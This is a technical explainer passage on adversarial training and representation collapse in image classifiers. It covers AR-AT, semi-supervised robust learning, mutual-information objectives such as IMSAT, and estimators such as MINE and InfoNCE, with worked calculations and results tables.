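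The full method, AR-AT, also matches several late layers and adds a predictor, a small network that maps z′ to an estimate of z before the comparison. With ResNet-18 it reaches about 88% clean and 49% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81% and 49% for TRADES. Waseda and colleagues also found gradient conflict in TRADES. Adding a stop-gradient, separate normalisation and a labelled loss on adversarial images raised its clean accuracy to 85.6% without changing its robustness.

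### Conflict or collapse?

In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Waseda and colleagues treated gradient conflict as a sign of "collapsing solutions". They presented the stop-gradient and predictor as ways to avoid such solutions, an idea they took from self-supervised learning. In the abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they mention only a gradient conflict between the two objectives.

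The later description fits the data better. The naive network classified 83% of clean images correctly, and a constant would have managed 10%. Fano's inequality converts an error rate e over K balanced classes into a lower bound on the mutual information between representation and class:

I(Y;Z) ≥ log K − h(e) − e·log(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For e = 0.171 the bound is 2.303 − 0.457 − 0.375 ≈ 1.47 nats. The naive network thus kept at least 64% of the maximum.

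Comparison with adversarial training without a matching term also suggests that the naive loss did not cause collapse, which would have damaged clean accuracy first. With ResNet-18, Waseda and colleagues measured 83.8% clean and 42.4% AutoAttack accuracy for that baseline. With the naive loss, clean accuracy was less than one point lower and robustness was four points higher. With WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy was the same as the baseline's and robustness was five points lower.

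There is some evidence of partial collapse, but it is weak. The average cosine similarity between clean and adversarial representations was 0.9985 in the naive network, against 0.942 in the baseline and 0.945 in AR-AT. However, this score compares each image only with its own adversarial copy, and a large component common to all images would raise it without affecting any prediction. The naive network's classes were also less clearly separated in a two-dimensional UMAP plot of 2,000 test images, but UMAP does not preserve distances faithfully. The similarity between representations of different images, or the effective rank of the representations, would be a better test.

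The weight of 30 was large enough to influence the network. A cosine distance of 0.058, as in the baseline, would have added 1.73 to the objective, not far below the 2.303 nats that a constant output adds in each classification term. The naive network reduced the distance to 0.0015, which adds only 0.045, and still distinguished most classes. In AR-AT, raising the weight from 10 to 120 lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy only from 87.9% to 86.5%. If AR-AT does collapse on CIFAR-10 at some weight, that weight is well above the usual range.

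"Conflict" is a little strong for the naive loss as a whole. The two gradients disagree in sign on 40% to 50% of the parameters and have an average similarity of 0.06. Unrelated gradients would give close to the same values, with disagreement on about half of the parameters and an average similarity of zero. The clearest evidence of opposition comes from the corruption half on its own.

Classification and consistency are most likely to compete near decision boundaries. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the images whose predicted class could change under an attack a tenth of the usual size. Reducing the perturbation of these images during training hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitably small perturbation improved its clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation of the other images greatly reduced robustness.

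From this Wang and colleagues argue that robustness requires the predicted label to stay the same but not the representation, which should change in proportion to the perturbation:

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ·( h(x′) − h(x) ),  for every μ between 0 and 1

Here h is the output of any layer and Δ = x′ − x. A method built on this idea avoids requiring identical representations where that reduces accuracy. But a constant h also satisfies the equation, because both sides are then zero, so labels are still needed to rule out collapse.

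### When only a few images have labels

When labels are scarce, most images contribute only to the consistency loss. A network could then fit the few labelled images and give all the others the same output, while keeping the total loss close to its minimum. The network's tendency to treat similar images alike works against this, because it spreads each label's influence to neighbouring images.

Uesato and colleagues tried two kinds of target for unlabelled images, and only fixed targets can penalize a constant output. With online targets, the loss on unlabelled images is the KL penalty of virtual adversarial training, which is zero for a constant output. With fixed targets, the loss is −log p(ŷ(x)|x′; θ), where ŷ(x) is the label predicted by a separate classifier. If these predicted labels are balanced over ten classes, a constant output has an average loss of at least 2.303 nats on the unlabelled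 images, so the protection given by the few real labels extends to the whole dataset.

Online targets didn't cause collapse when training also included a loss on labelled data. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, online targets with 1,000 labels gave about the same robustness as fixed targets. On CIFAR-10, fixed targets did clearly better once there were many unlabelled images. Combining the two kinds of target worked best.

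The predicted labels don't need to be very accurate. Uesato and colleagues varied the error rate of the separate classifier on CIFAR-10 from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed for error rates up to 23%, and at 48% the method still beat purely supervised training on the same 4,000 labels by 6.3 points. They suggest that the network mainly learns from the unlabelled images to keep its predictions stable, and that wrong but consistent labels also work for this.

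Label errors do reduce an accurate model's advantage over a constant prediction, though. If half of the labels are wrong at random, even a model that identifies every true class has a loss of 0.693 + 0.5 × log 9 ≈ 1.79 nats. Its advantage falls from 2.30 nats to 0.51, and the largest consistency weight at which the labels still prevent collapse falls with it.

### How many labels are enough?

In theory, very few labels can be enough. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) shows that if there are as many unlabelled examples as a supervised method would need labelled ones, the number of labels can be arbitrarily smaller than earlier methods required. Ordinary learning theory measures a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For robust learning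 with unlabelled data, the relevant measure counts only labellings that stay the same across each point's allowed perturbations, so it can be far lower.

The procedure behind the result resembles training with fixed targets. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes a first classifier that labels the unlabelled data and a robust learner that then trains on those labels. The paper notes that the saving holds in the realisable case, where some classifier in the family makes no errors even under attack. Without that assumption, the smaller count no longer bounds the number of labels needed. The best image networks still make many errors under attack, so the guarantee does not carry over to them directly.

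In experiments on CIFAR-10, a few dozen labels can be enough if the predicted labels are good. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method, SNORD, with a reimplementation of the combined method of Uesato and colleagues, using ResNet-18 for both.

| Share of images with labels | Uesato and colleagues: clean / AutoAttack | SNORD: clean / AutoAttack |
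|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.9% / 11.3% | 71.7% / 47.1% |
| 1% | 49.8% / 27.2% | 80.6% / 49.5% |
| 10% | 76.3% / 46.1% | 82.7% / 49.1% |

When 0.1% of the images are labelled, each class has only four or five labelled images. The older method's AutoAttack accuracy is then close to 10%, which is what a constant classifier would get. But the network has not collapsed completely, since its clean accuracy is more than twice its AutoAttack accuracy and the attack still changes many of its predictions. Poor labels are a more likely cause of the low AutoAttack accuracy.

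SNORD's training loss has the same form as that of TRADES, except that most of the labels are predicted. Wu and colleagues took those labels from FixMatch, an existing method for learning from few labels that itself relies on consistency under ordinary image alterations. With 1% of labels, switching to FixMatch's predictions raised AutoAttack accuracy from 31.7% to 48.7%, while SNORD's other two components added less than one point.

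Harder datasets need more labels. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues found that robustness and clean accuracy dropped sharply as the share of predicted labels that were wrong rose from 30% to about 50%. SNORD's accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.0% with 1% of the labels, again four or five per class, and 23.9% with 10%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, SNORD reached 15.3% with 10% of the labels, while TRADES reached 17.4% with all of them.

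## How does a mutual-information term rule out a constant output?

When training uses no labels, no classification loss penalises a constant output. A mutual-information term can fill this gap, because it rewards outputs that depend on the input. The objective becomes

min_θ R(f) − λ · I(X;Y)

where R(f) is the consistency loss, λ is a weight, and Y is a label sampled from the network's predicted probabilities, not the true class. As before, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). H(Y) is the entropy of the average prediction, and H(Y|X) is the average entropy of the individual predictions.

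If a network outputs the same probabilities c for every image, its average prediction is also c. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions then both equal H(c), so their difference, the mutual information, is zero. The consistency loss is also zero because the output never changes, so the objective is 0 for any weight λ on the mutual information. A network with a consistency loss of 0.2 and 2 nats of mutual information has an objective of 0.2 − 2λ, which is lower than the constant network's when λ exceeds 0.1.

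Only a constant output has zero mutual information. This follows from another way of writing it:

I(X;Y) = E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p̄(y) ) ]

where p̄ is the average prediction. The average is zero only if every prediction equals p̄. The consistency loss thus penalises the distance between an image's prediction and that of its adversarial copy, while the mutual-information term rewards the distance between an image's prediction and the average.

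### Why both entropies are needed

If training only lowers H(Y|X), a network that answers "cat" with certainty for every image is still a solution. Raising H(Y) alone allows a network that gives every class the same probability for every image, which maximizes H(Y). With a KL consistency loss, this second network also has R = 0, so no network can do better on R(f) − λ·H(Y).

Xie and colleagues point out that taking the difference of the two entropies rules out both constants. According to *Transformation-based Regularization for Information-based Deep Clustering* (Peng, Desrosiers and Pedersoli, 2019), Bridle, Heading and MacKay introduced the combined criterion for clustering in 1991 under the name "firm but fair". A network is "firm" if it confidently assigns each image to one class, and "fair" if it uses all classes equally.

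An example with four images, two of cats and two of dogs, shows what the criterion can and cannot do. The network has two output classes, A and B.

| Output | Probability of A for cat 1, cat 2, dog 1, dog 2 | H(Y) | H(Y\|X) | I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform output | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Correct balanced split | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
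| Wrong balanced split | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The wrong split puts a cat and a dog in each class, but its mutual information is still ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes and the same as for the correct split. The number of such ties grows quickly with the size of the dataset. Twenty images can be grouped into ten pairs in 654,729,075 ways, and each grouping reaches the maximum of 2.303 nats for ten classes. The term therefore prevents collapse but doesn't determine which distinctions the model keeps.

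### How consistency chooses among the splits

The consistency loss is meant to supply that guidance. Suppose each image is a single number, with the cats at 0 and 1 and the dogs at 5 and 6, and an attacker can shift any number by up to 0.6. The correct split needs only one boundary, which can lie at 3, out of the attacker's reach. The wrong split needs one boundary between the two cats and another between the two dogs. Wherever these boundaries lie, each is within 0.5 of an image, so the attacker can change that image's class. Both splits have 0.693 nats of mutual information, but only the correct one can have a consistency loss of zero.

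This works when the gaps between classes are wider than the gaps within them, because the boundaries then fall in regions with few images. It fails if some other balanced grouping has equally wide gaps. For example, a set of photographs might divide just as cleanly into bright and dark pictures, and small perturbations would not show that brightness is the wrong criterion.

### Information about the input or about the adversarial copy

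The term can also measure the mutual information between the outputs for a clean image and its adversarial copy, written I(Y;Y′) for predicted labels and I(Z;Z′) for representations. Both are also zero when the output is constant. I(Y;Y′) can never exceed I(X;Y), because the two labels are related only through the image.

Unlike I(X;Y), I(Y;Y′) depends on the attack. If a network splits cats and dogs correctly, I(X;Y) is 0.693 nats however easily an attack fools it. If the attack flips a quarter of the predictions at random, I(Y;Y′) is 0.131 nats, and if it flips half of them, I(Y;Y′) is zero. But if the attack flips every prediction, I(Y;Y′) is 0.693 again, because the clean prediction still determines the attacked one. As Peng and colleagues point out, a high value requires the two outputs to carry the same information, not to be equal, so a consistency loss is still needed to make them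 agree.

The difference matters more for representations. If an encoder gives each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images a different vector, I(X;Z) over those images is log 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats, the maximum, even if the vectors differ only in the sixth decimal place. Maximising I(X;Z) therefore rules out an exactly constant representation but allows an almost constant one. I(Z;Z′) falls when attacks make the representations of different images overlap, which is more likely if those representations are close together. I(X;Y) can be calculated directly from softmax probabilities, whereas high-dimensional vectors usually need an estimator such as InfoNCE.

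Peng and colleagues compared I(X;Y) and I(Y;Y′) as training objectives for clustering images without labels. They scored each network by clustering accuracy, the share of images in the right class under the best one-to-one matching of clusters to classes. With altered copies made by random crops, flips and colour changes, training on I(Y;Y′) reached 97.9% on MNIST and 31.9% on CIFAR-10, while training on I(X;Y) reached 42.6% and 16.6%. I(Y;Y′) had an advantage, though, because the networks trained on I(X;Y) alone never saw altered copies.

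With adversarial copies from virtual adversarial training, I(Y;Y′) scored only 11.3% on MNIST, about what a single cluster containing every digit would score. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the attack being designed to raise the cross-entropy rather than lower the mutual information. Using a form of worst-case mutual information, in which the attack targets the mutual information itself, raised the score to 70.1%. The copies from virtual adversarial training were much more useful in a separate consistency loss, which gave 97.7% when combined with I(X;Y).

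### IMSAT

Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017) introduced this last combination, called IMSAT, in *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*. It is an early and clear example of pairing a mutual-information term with an adversarial consistency loss.

IMSAT builds on regularised information maximisation (RIM), which Gomes, Krause and Perona proposed in 2010. RIM minimises R(θ) − λ·I(X;Y), where R(θ) penalises complicated classifiers, for instance through weight decay. Weight decay makes the whole function smoother, but it does not specify which changes to an input should leave the output alone. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a cross-entropy version of the penalty from virtual adversarial training:

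−Σ_y p(y|x; θ̂) log p(y|x + r; θ)

As in the original KL penalty, θ̂ stays fixed during each step and r is the worst perturbation. Because the target is fixed, the two versions have equal gradients. The length of r is limited to a quarter of the distance from x to its tenth-nearest neighbour, so the attack is weaker where data points are crowded together.

H(Y|X) is an average over images, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. H(Y) is harder to estimate because it is the entropy of an average over the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues used the average over a batch of 250 images instead, which gives an estimate that is too low on average because random batches are uneven by chance. For confident predictions spread evenly over K clusters, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2B) for a batch of B images. With 250 images, that is 0.02 nats for ten clusters and 0.2 for a hundred. Hu and colleagues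 show that the batch version overestimates the imbalance between clusters, so reducing this overestimate also limits the true imbalance.

The error becomes serious with many clusters and small batches. If a network confidently assigns each of 64 images to one cluster, the entropy of the average prediction is at most log 64 ≈ 4.2 nats, while an even spread over 10,000 clusters has an entropy of 9.2 nats. Silva and Ramírez Rivera (2022) saw the effect in *Representation Learning via Consistent Assignment of Views to Clusters*, where they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a similar entropy term and tested the representations with a linear classifier. With batches of 64, accuracy fell from 38.7% to 34.1% as they raised the number of clusters from 100 to 10,000. With batches of 1,024, it fell only from 41.3% to 40.7%.

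**The class-balance constraint.** For K clusters, H(Y) = log K − KL(p̄ ‖ uniform), so raising H(Y) means pulling the average prediction towards equal shares. RIM allows other target shares q in place of the uniform ones. In preliminary experiments, Hu and colleagues found that the average prediction could still end up far from the target, so they turned this part of the objective into a constraint:

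min_θ R(θ) + λ · H(Y|X),  subject to KL(p̄ ‖ q) ≤ δ

To solve it, they added a penalty for exceeding δ and raised its weight in steps until the solution met the constraint. They set δ to 1% of log K. With ten clusters and equal target shares, this lets one cluster grow from 10% of the data to about 17% if the others shrink equally.

Hu and colleagues tested IMSAT on eight datasets, using a network with two hidden layers. The network received raw pixels only for MNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. For SVHN, the inputs were GIST features, a hand-designed description of each image in 960 numbers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they were features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. The table gives clustering accuracy, averaged over twelve runs for every method except K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Deep RIM uses the same kind of network and the same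 mutual-information term as IMSAT, but with weight decay instead of a consistency loss.

| Dataset | K-means | Deep RIM | IMSAT, random perturbations | IMSAT, adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.2% | 58.5% | 89.6% | 98.4% |
| SVHN | 17.9% | 26.8% | 35.9% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.4% | 40.3% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.5% | 13.4% | 24.7% | 27.5% |

Deep RIM scored 58.5% on MNIST. A single cluster would score 11%, so the network did not collapse, but it grouped many digits wrongly. Adding a consistency loss to the same mutual-information term corrected most of those groupings. Searching for the worst perturbation added another 9 points on MNIST and 21 on SVHN, but did not improve the score on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues tested the trained networks only on unaltered inputs, so these experiments don't measure robust accuracy.

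The choice of perturbation matters because it determines which differences the model is trained to ignore. On Omniglot, IMSAT scored 24.0% with adversarial perturbations, 45.1% with small rotations, shifts and stretches, and 70.0% with both. The gain is somewhat inflated because Hu and colleagues had enlarged the dataset with twenty distorted copies of each drawing, made by the same procedure as the rotations, shifts and stretches.

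In their study of deep clustering, Zhang and colleagues found a case where small perturbations give too little guidance. They ran IMSAT on points arranged in two concentric rings, where each ring is a class. It averaged 71.3% over seven runs and varied widely between them, while spectral clustering, which follows chains of neighbouring points, scored 100%. A straight cut through the centre also gives two equal groups, and an attack can move only the few points near the cut across it. The wrong split therefore reaches the full 0.693 nats with only a small loss of consistency.

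### Why a re-implementation scored much lower

When Peng and colleagues re-implemented IMSAT in 2019, they got 97.7% on MNIST, close to the original result, but only 18.4% on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% on SVHN. Unlike the original, their version used convolutional networks, took raw pixels as input, and used a fixed perturbation size instead of one based on neighbouring points. They argue that basing the size on neighbouring points works only where distances between inputs are meaningful, which is doubtful for the pixels of photographs.

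On CIFAR-10, the inputs explain the gap. Peng and colleagues also ran their version on ResNet-50 features and reached 75.5%, compared with the original 45.6%. The reason for this difference is unclear, though the two sets of ResNet-50 features may have differed in quality. The original figure is sound, since Zhang and colleagues got 45.0% when they ran IMSAT on the features that Hu and colleagues had published.

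The evidence is less complete on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues again came close to the original result, with 54.8% on the GIST features. But neither they nor Peng and colleagues changed the inputs alone, so the network and the perturbation size may account for part of the 40-point gap. K-means also scores only 17.9% on the GIST features, so they don't make the digits easy to separate. The different inputs are probably the main cause on SVHN too, but this inference rests only on the analogy with CIFAR-10.

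The low scores probably come from evenly sized clusters that don't match the true classes, rather than from collapse. Peng and colleagues chose the weight on H(Y) so that the clusters filled evenly. On SVHN, where the most common digit makes up 19% of the images, a single cluster would have scored 19%, which is higher than their network's 17.1%. A convolutional network working on pixels can divide photographs into ten equal groups in many ways, and insensitivity to small perturbations rules out few of them.

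### When the classes are not balanced

H(Y) is highest when all clusters are the same size, so maximising it is the wrong target if the true classes differ in size. Suppose 90% of the images show cats and 10% show dogs. H(Y) is 0.325 nats for the correct split and 0.693 for a split that puts half of the images in each cluster, so the term favours the wrong split by 0.368 nats. The correct split has the lower total loss only if its consistency loss is lower by more than 0.368λ, so a small weight λ does less harm here than a large one.

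If the true shares are known, they can serve as the target q. Hu and colleagues used equal shares throughout, even for Reuters, a set of news stories in four categories. The largest category holds 43% of the stories and the smallest 8%, so no method that produces exactly equal clusters could score above 82%. IMSAT scored 71.0%. The same limit for SVHN is about 85%, and IMSAT scored 57.3%, so imbalance alone does not explain most of the errors there.

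Even a balanced dataset yields unbalanced batches. In a random batch of 64 images from ten equal classes, the number of images from any one class has a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 2.4. Strongly pushing the predictions in each batch towards equal class shares therefore penalises correct predictions.

A softer approach trades balance against the network's own predictions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning via Mutual Information Regularized Assignment*, compute a target wᵢ for each image i in a batch and train the network to predict it from a differently altered copy of the image. The targets minimise

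(1/B) Σᵢ KL(wᵢ ‖ pᵢ) − β · I

where pᵢ is the network's prediction and I is the mutual information between the target labels and the images in the batch. At the optimum, the target for cluster j is proportional to

pᵢⱼ^(1/(1−β)) · w̄ⱼ^(−β/(1−β))

where w̄ⱼ is the cluster's average share. With β = 0.5 this is pᵢⱼ²/w̄ⱼ. Squaring makes the target more confident, and dividing by the share favours clusters with few images. If one cluster holds 80% of the batch and the other 20%, a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) becomes a target of (0.36, 0.64). A confident prediction of (0.95, 0.05) stays with the large cluster, at about (0.99, 0.01), so the clusters need not end up equal.

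Lee and colleagues compared their method with SwAV, which forces equal shares. After 400 epochs on ImageNet, a linear classifier scored 75.6% on their representations and 74.6% on SwAV's. The result shows that forcing equal shares is unnecessary, but it does not test the method on unbalanced data, because ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size.

### Choosing the weight

If the weight is too small, a network near a constant output may stay there. A labelled loss has a non-zero slope at the constant, but mutual information is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero. What happens nearby depends on the second-order terms. Let the logits be s·u(x), where s is small and the entries of u(x) average zero over the K classes. For a KL consistency loss,

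R ≈ s²A/(2K)  and  I(X;Y) ≈ s²V/(2K)

where A is the average squared distance by which the attack moves u(x), and V is the average squared distance of u(x) from its mean over all images. The objective R − λI falls as s grows from zero only if λ > A/V. If the attack moves u(x) half as far as it typically lies from the mean, A/V is 0.25. With a weight below that, training shrinks the logits back towards the constant.

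Computing targets separately does not fully prevent collapse. Lee and colleagues note that their method avoids collapse unless training starts from a collapsed state. In that state all predictions are equal and the best targets equal those predictions, so the network has nothing new to learn.

Silva and Ramírez Rivera observed a threshold in practice. Their method, CARL, assigns two randomly altered copies of an image to K clusters and minimises

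−log⟨p, p′⟩ + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ uniform)

where ⟨p, p′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching probabilities. The first part is zero only when both predictions put full confidence in the same cluster, so it also takes over the role of H(Y|X). Without the second part, or with its weight below a certain value, the assignments collapsed. With a large weight throughout, the network avoided collapse but learned less useful representations. On STL-10, a set of photographs, lowering the weight from 2 to 1 over the first 100 of 200 epochs worked better than any constant weight they tried.

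The form of the loss may explain why lowering the weight λ during training helps. An undecided output has a loss of log K and a confident constant has a loss of λ·log K, so when λ is below 1, a network that starts undecided can lower its loss by collapsing. If the first part of the loss equals r for a balanced clustering, that clustering has a lower loss than the confident constant only if λ > r/log K. With 300 clusters, λ must exceed 0.70 early in training, when r is 4, but only 0.18 once r has dropped to 1. These experiments used ordinary image alterations. An attacker keeps r higher, so adversarial training would probably need a larger weight for longer.

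Many implementations weight the two entropies separately. Zhang and colleagues ran IMSAT on real data with a reward of 0.4·H(Y) − 0.1·H(Y|X), which is not a multiple of the mutual information. A confident, balanced clustering scores 0.4·log K, an undecided output scores 0.3·log K, and a confident constant output scores zero. Compared with a weight of 0.1 on both entropies, this quadruples the clustering's advantage over the confident constant and leaves its advantage over the undecided output unchanged.

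The best weight is hard to identify without labels. Hu and colleagues tried eight values between 0.025 and 3.2 and used the true classes to pick one that worked well across all eight datasets. They chose 0.1 for adversarial perturbations, 0.05 for random ones and 1.6 for a linear classifier with adversarial perturbations. Peng and colleagues took the smallest weight on H(Y) that kept the clusters evenly filled. Their rule needs no labels, but it only guards against collapse, and the network that scored 18.4% on CIFAR-10 was trained with a weight chosen this way.

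## How is mutual information estimated during training, and where do the estimates fail?

When a network sorts images into a few classes, its softmax probabilities give the mutual information almost directly, apart from a small error from averaging over a batch. A representation is a vector of perhaps 128 real numbers, which is too many to estimate mutual information by counting the images that fall into each bin. Cutting each coordinate into just two bins gives 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings from many neurons, which *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) attributes to the exponential growth in the number of possible response patterns. The usual workaround is to train a classifier to recognise which inputs and representations belong together.

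### Neural critics

Mutual information is the average logarithm of a ratio of probability densities:

I(X;Z) = E[ ln( p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) ) ]

The ratio exceeds 1 for pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance. A neural critic is a second network, T(x, z), that learns to give such pairs high scores. Within each batch, it compares matched pairs, where an image is paired with its own representation, to shuffled pairs, where the representation comes from a randomly picked image.

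The estimator introduced in *MINE* (2018) trains the critic to maximise

E_matched[ T ] − ln E_shuffled[ e^T ]

With exact averages, this value never exceeds the true mutual information, whatever the critic, and equals it when T is the logarithm of the density ratio. For example, if two equally common images have different representations, shuffling matches each image with its own representation half of the time, so the ratio is 2 for correct pairs and 0 for wrong ones. A critic that scores correct pairs ln 2 and wrong pairs extremely low makes the first term 0.693 and the second ln(½ · 2 + ½ · 0) = 0. The estimate is then 0.693 nats, which is the true mutual information. If the representation is constant, matched and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, and the best possible value is zero. Training updates both the encoder and the critic to raise the estimate, which pushes the encoder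 away from a constant representation.

Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization*, reasoned that training needs a quantity to raise, not an accurate measurement. Their method, Deep InfoMax, can use several estimators, including a Jensen-Shannon objective:

E_matched[ −sp(−T) ] − E_shuffled[ sp(T) ],  with sp(t) = ln(1 + e^t)

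The Jensen-Shannon objective is the negative loss of a binary classifier (the critic) that decides whether a pair is matched. When the representation collapses, the best critic scores every pair 0, and the objective equals −2 ln 2 ≈ −1.39. When the critic separates matched from unmatched pairs perfectly, the objective is close to 0. Its range is therefore only 1.39, however much information the representation carries. Hjelm and colleagues found it more stable than MINE's formula.

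The critic in Deep InfoMax compares the representation with a grid of features from an earlier layer of the encoder, rather than with raw pixels. These features come either from the same image or from another image in the batch. A "local" version scores each position in the grid separately and averages the results. This favours information that many parts of an image share over noise in a single patch, which would raise only one of the scores.

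### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), turns the yes-or-no question into a multiple-choice one. In an adversarial setting, a batch of N images gives N clean representations zᵢ and N adversarial ones z′ᵢ. For each zᵢ, the model must pick out its partner z′ᵢ from all N adversarial representations. With a scoring function s, the loss is

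L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln( exp(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)) )

and the bound on mutual information is

I(Z;Z′) ≥ ln N − L

If the network collapses completely, all the scores are equal. Each fraction is then 1/N, the loss is ln N, and the bound is zero. For a batch of 256, the loss is 5.55, the same as random guessing.

Partial collapse gives a value in between. Suppose a batch holds 25 images from each of ten classes and the network maps each class to a single point. An ideal scoring function can rule out the 225 images from other classes but cannot distinguish among the remaining 25. The loss is ln 25 ≈ 3.22 and the bound is ln 250 − ln 25 = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, which equals the information about the class.

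Because L cannot be negative, the bound cannot exceed ln N. With a batch of 256, that limit is 5.55 nats, however large the true mutual information is. An encoder that keeps all CIFAR-10 training images distinct has 10.8 nats of mutual information, and an estimate that high would require a batch of at least 50,000. Doubling the batch raises the limit by 0.69 nats but quadruples the number of scores to compute. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes the mutual information for natural images as likely to exceed the limit.

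The bound falls short even below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved a sharper limit, which in nats is

I − ln( 1 + (e^I − 1)/N )

With a batch of 256 and a true value of 5.55 nats, InfoNCE can reach at most 4.85.

The ceiling on the estimate matters less for preventing collapse than for measuring information. A collapsed network has an estimate of zero, and distinguishing ten balanced classes takes only 2.30 nats. Even with ImageNet's thousand classes, which take 6.9 nats, the loss still pushes a collapsed network's estimate well above zero.

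### Distinct but almost identical representations

Computing mutual information exactly would still leave a more basic difficulty, which is that an almost constant representation can keep all the information about the image. This is possible because an invertible transformation of either variable leaves their mutual information unchanged, as *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) explains.

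Shrinking every representation by the same factor does not change the exact mutual information, whether I(X;Z) or I(Z;Z′). This is a problem when training combines it with a squared-distance consistency loss R, because shrinking lowers any R above zero and so lowers R − λI for every weight λ. The objective has no best non-constant solution, because a smaller copy of any such representation always scores better. The information disappears only when all the vectors are exactly zero, and training can get as close to that point as numerical precision allows.

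Measuring spread by entropy, as *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) does, doesn't help. Halving a 128-dimensional vector lowers both H(Z) and H(Z|X) by 128 ln 2 ≈ 89 nats, so their difference, the mutual information, stays the same.

In practice, normalisation and a simple critic help prevent collapse. Scaling each vector to length 1 rules out plain shrinkage, though a network can still crowd its representations into a narrow cone by adding a large shared vector before scaling. InfoNCE usually penalises this crowding, because the score it typically gives each pair has no trainable part that could magnify small differences. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as the cosine similarity divided by a constant τ, called the temperature.

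Suppose τ is 0.1 and all the cosine similarities in a batch of 256 lie between 0.999 and 1. The scores then differ by at most 0.01, so the bound is at most 0.01 nats. A flexible critic could magnify the same differences and, if each adversarial copy stayed identifiable, raise the bound to nearly 5.55 nats.

The cosine score also rewards agreement between z and z′, whereas exact mutual information does not. If an attack flipped the sign of every representation (z′ = −z), it would destroy no information. But with τ = 0.1 and the representations of unrelated images at right angles, the InfoNCE bound would be about −10 nats. InfoNCE with a cosine score therefore acts partly as a consistency loss and partly as a measure of how widely the representations spread.

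The temperature τ also affects the reported value, even when the representations stay the same. If 256 representations match their adversarial copies exactly and point in directions as far apart as possible, the bound is 5.53 nats at τ = 0.1 but only 1.98 nats at τ = 0.5.

### Do tighter bounds give better representations?

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested whether these methods succeed because they maximise mutual information. They cut MNIST digits into top and bottom halves and trained one encoder for each half to maximise the estimated mutual information between the two representations. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the digit from the top half's representation. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of the top half scored about 85%.

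In the first experiment the encoders were invertible by design, so the true mutual information was the same for every setting of the weights. The estimate and the classifier's accuracy still rose during training. Tschannen and colleagues then trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make linear classification as hard as possible. A linear classifier was less accurate on this encoder's output than on raw pixels, although the true mutual information was also at its maximum. Likewise, a PNG file contains the whole picture, but a linear classifier would struggle to classify the picture from the compressed bits.

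In a third experiment they varied the critic. They measured tightness with the NWJ bound, a close relative of MINE's formula:

E_matched[ T ] − E_shuffled[ e^(T−1) ]

The most flexible critic, a small network that received both representations together, gave a tighter bound on mutual information than two simpler ones. But the encoders trained with it barely beat raw pixels, while those trained with the simplest critic, a bilinear form zᵀWz′, did clearly better despite the loosest bound. When convolutional and fully connected encoders were trained to reach the same estimate, either 2 or 4 nats, the convolutional ones gave better representations, even though both designs reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

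These experiments used small networks and halves of digit images, and they measured only clean accuracy. Still, they show that a higher estimate of mutual information, or even a higher true value, does not guarantee a more useful representation. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that InfoNCE works because it resembles metric learning, which trains a network to place related items closer together than unrelated ones.

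Ryu and colleagues tested the question again with a more accurate estimator. InfoNCE learns the density ratio only up to an unknown factor, because multiplying every option's score by the same number doesn't change which option scores highest. They determined the factor by adding batches with no true partner and a "none of these" answer. On a benchmark of Gaussian data, MNIST images and text embeddings, the new estimator's results were closer to the true values than those of existing estimators. They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without labels, using batches of 256, and tested the representations with a linear classifier.

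| Training objective | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 66.0% |
| InfoNCE with "none of these" | 65.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 61.7% |
| Spherical score | 4.3% |

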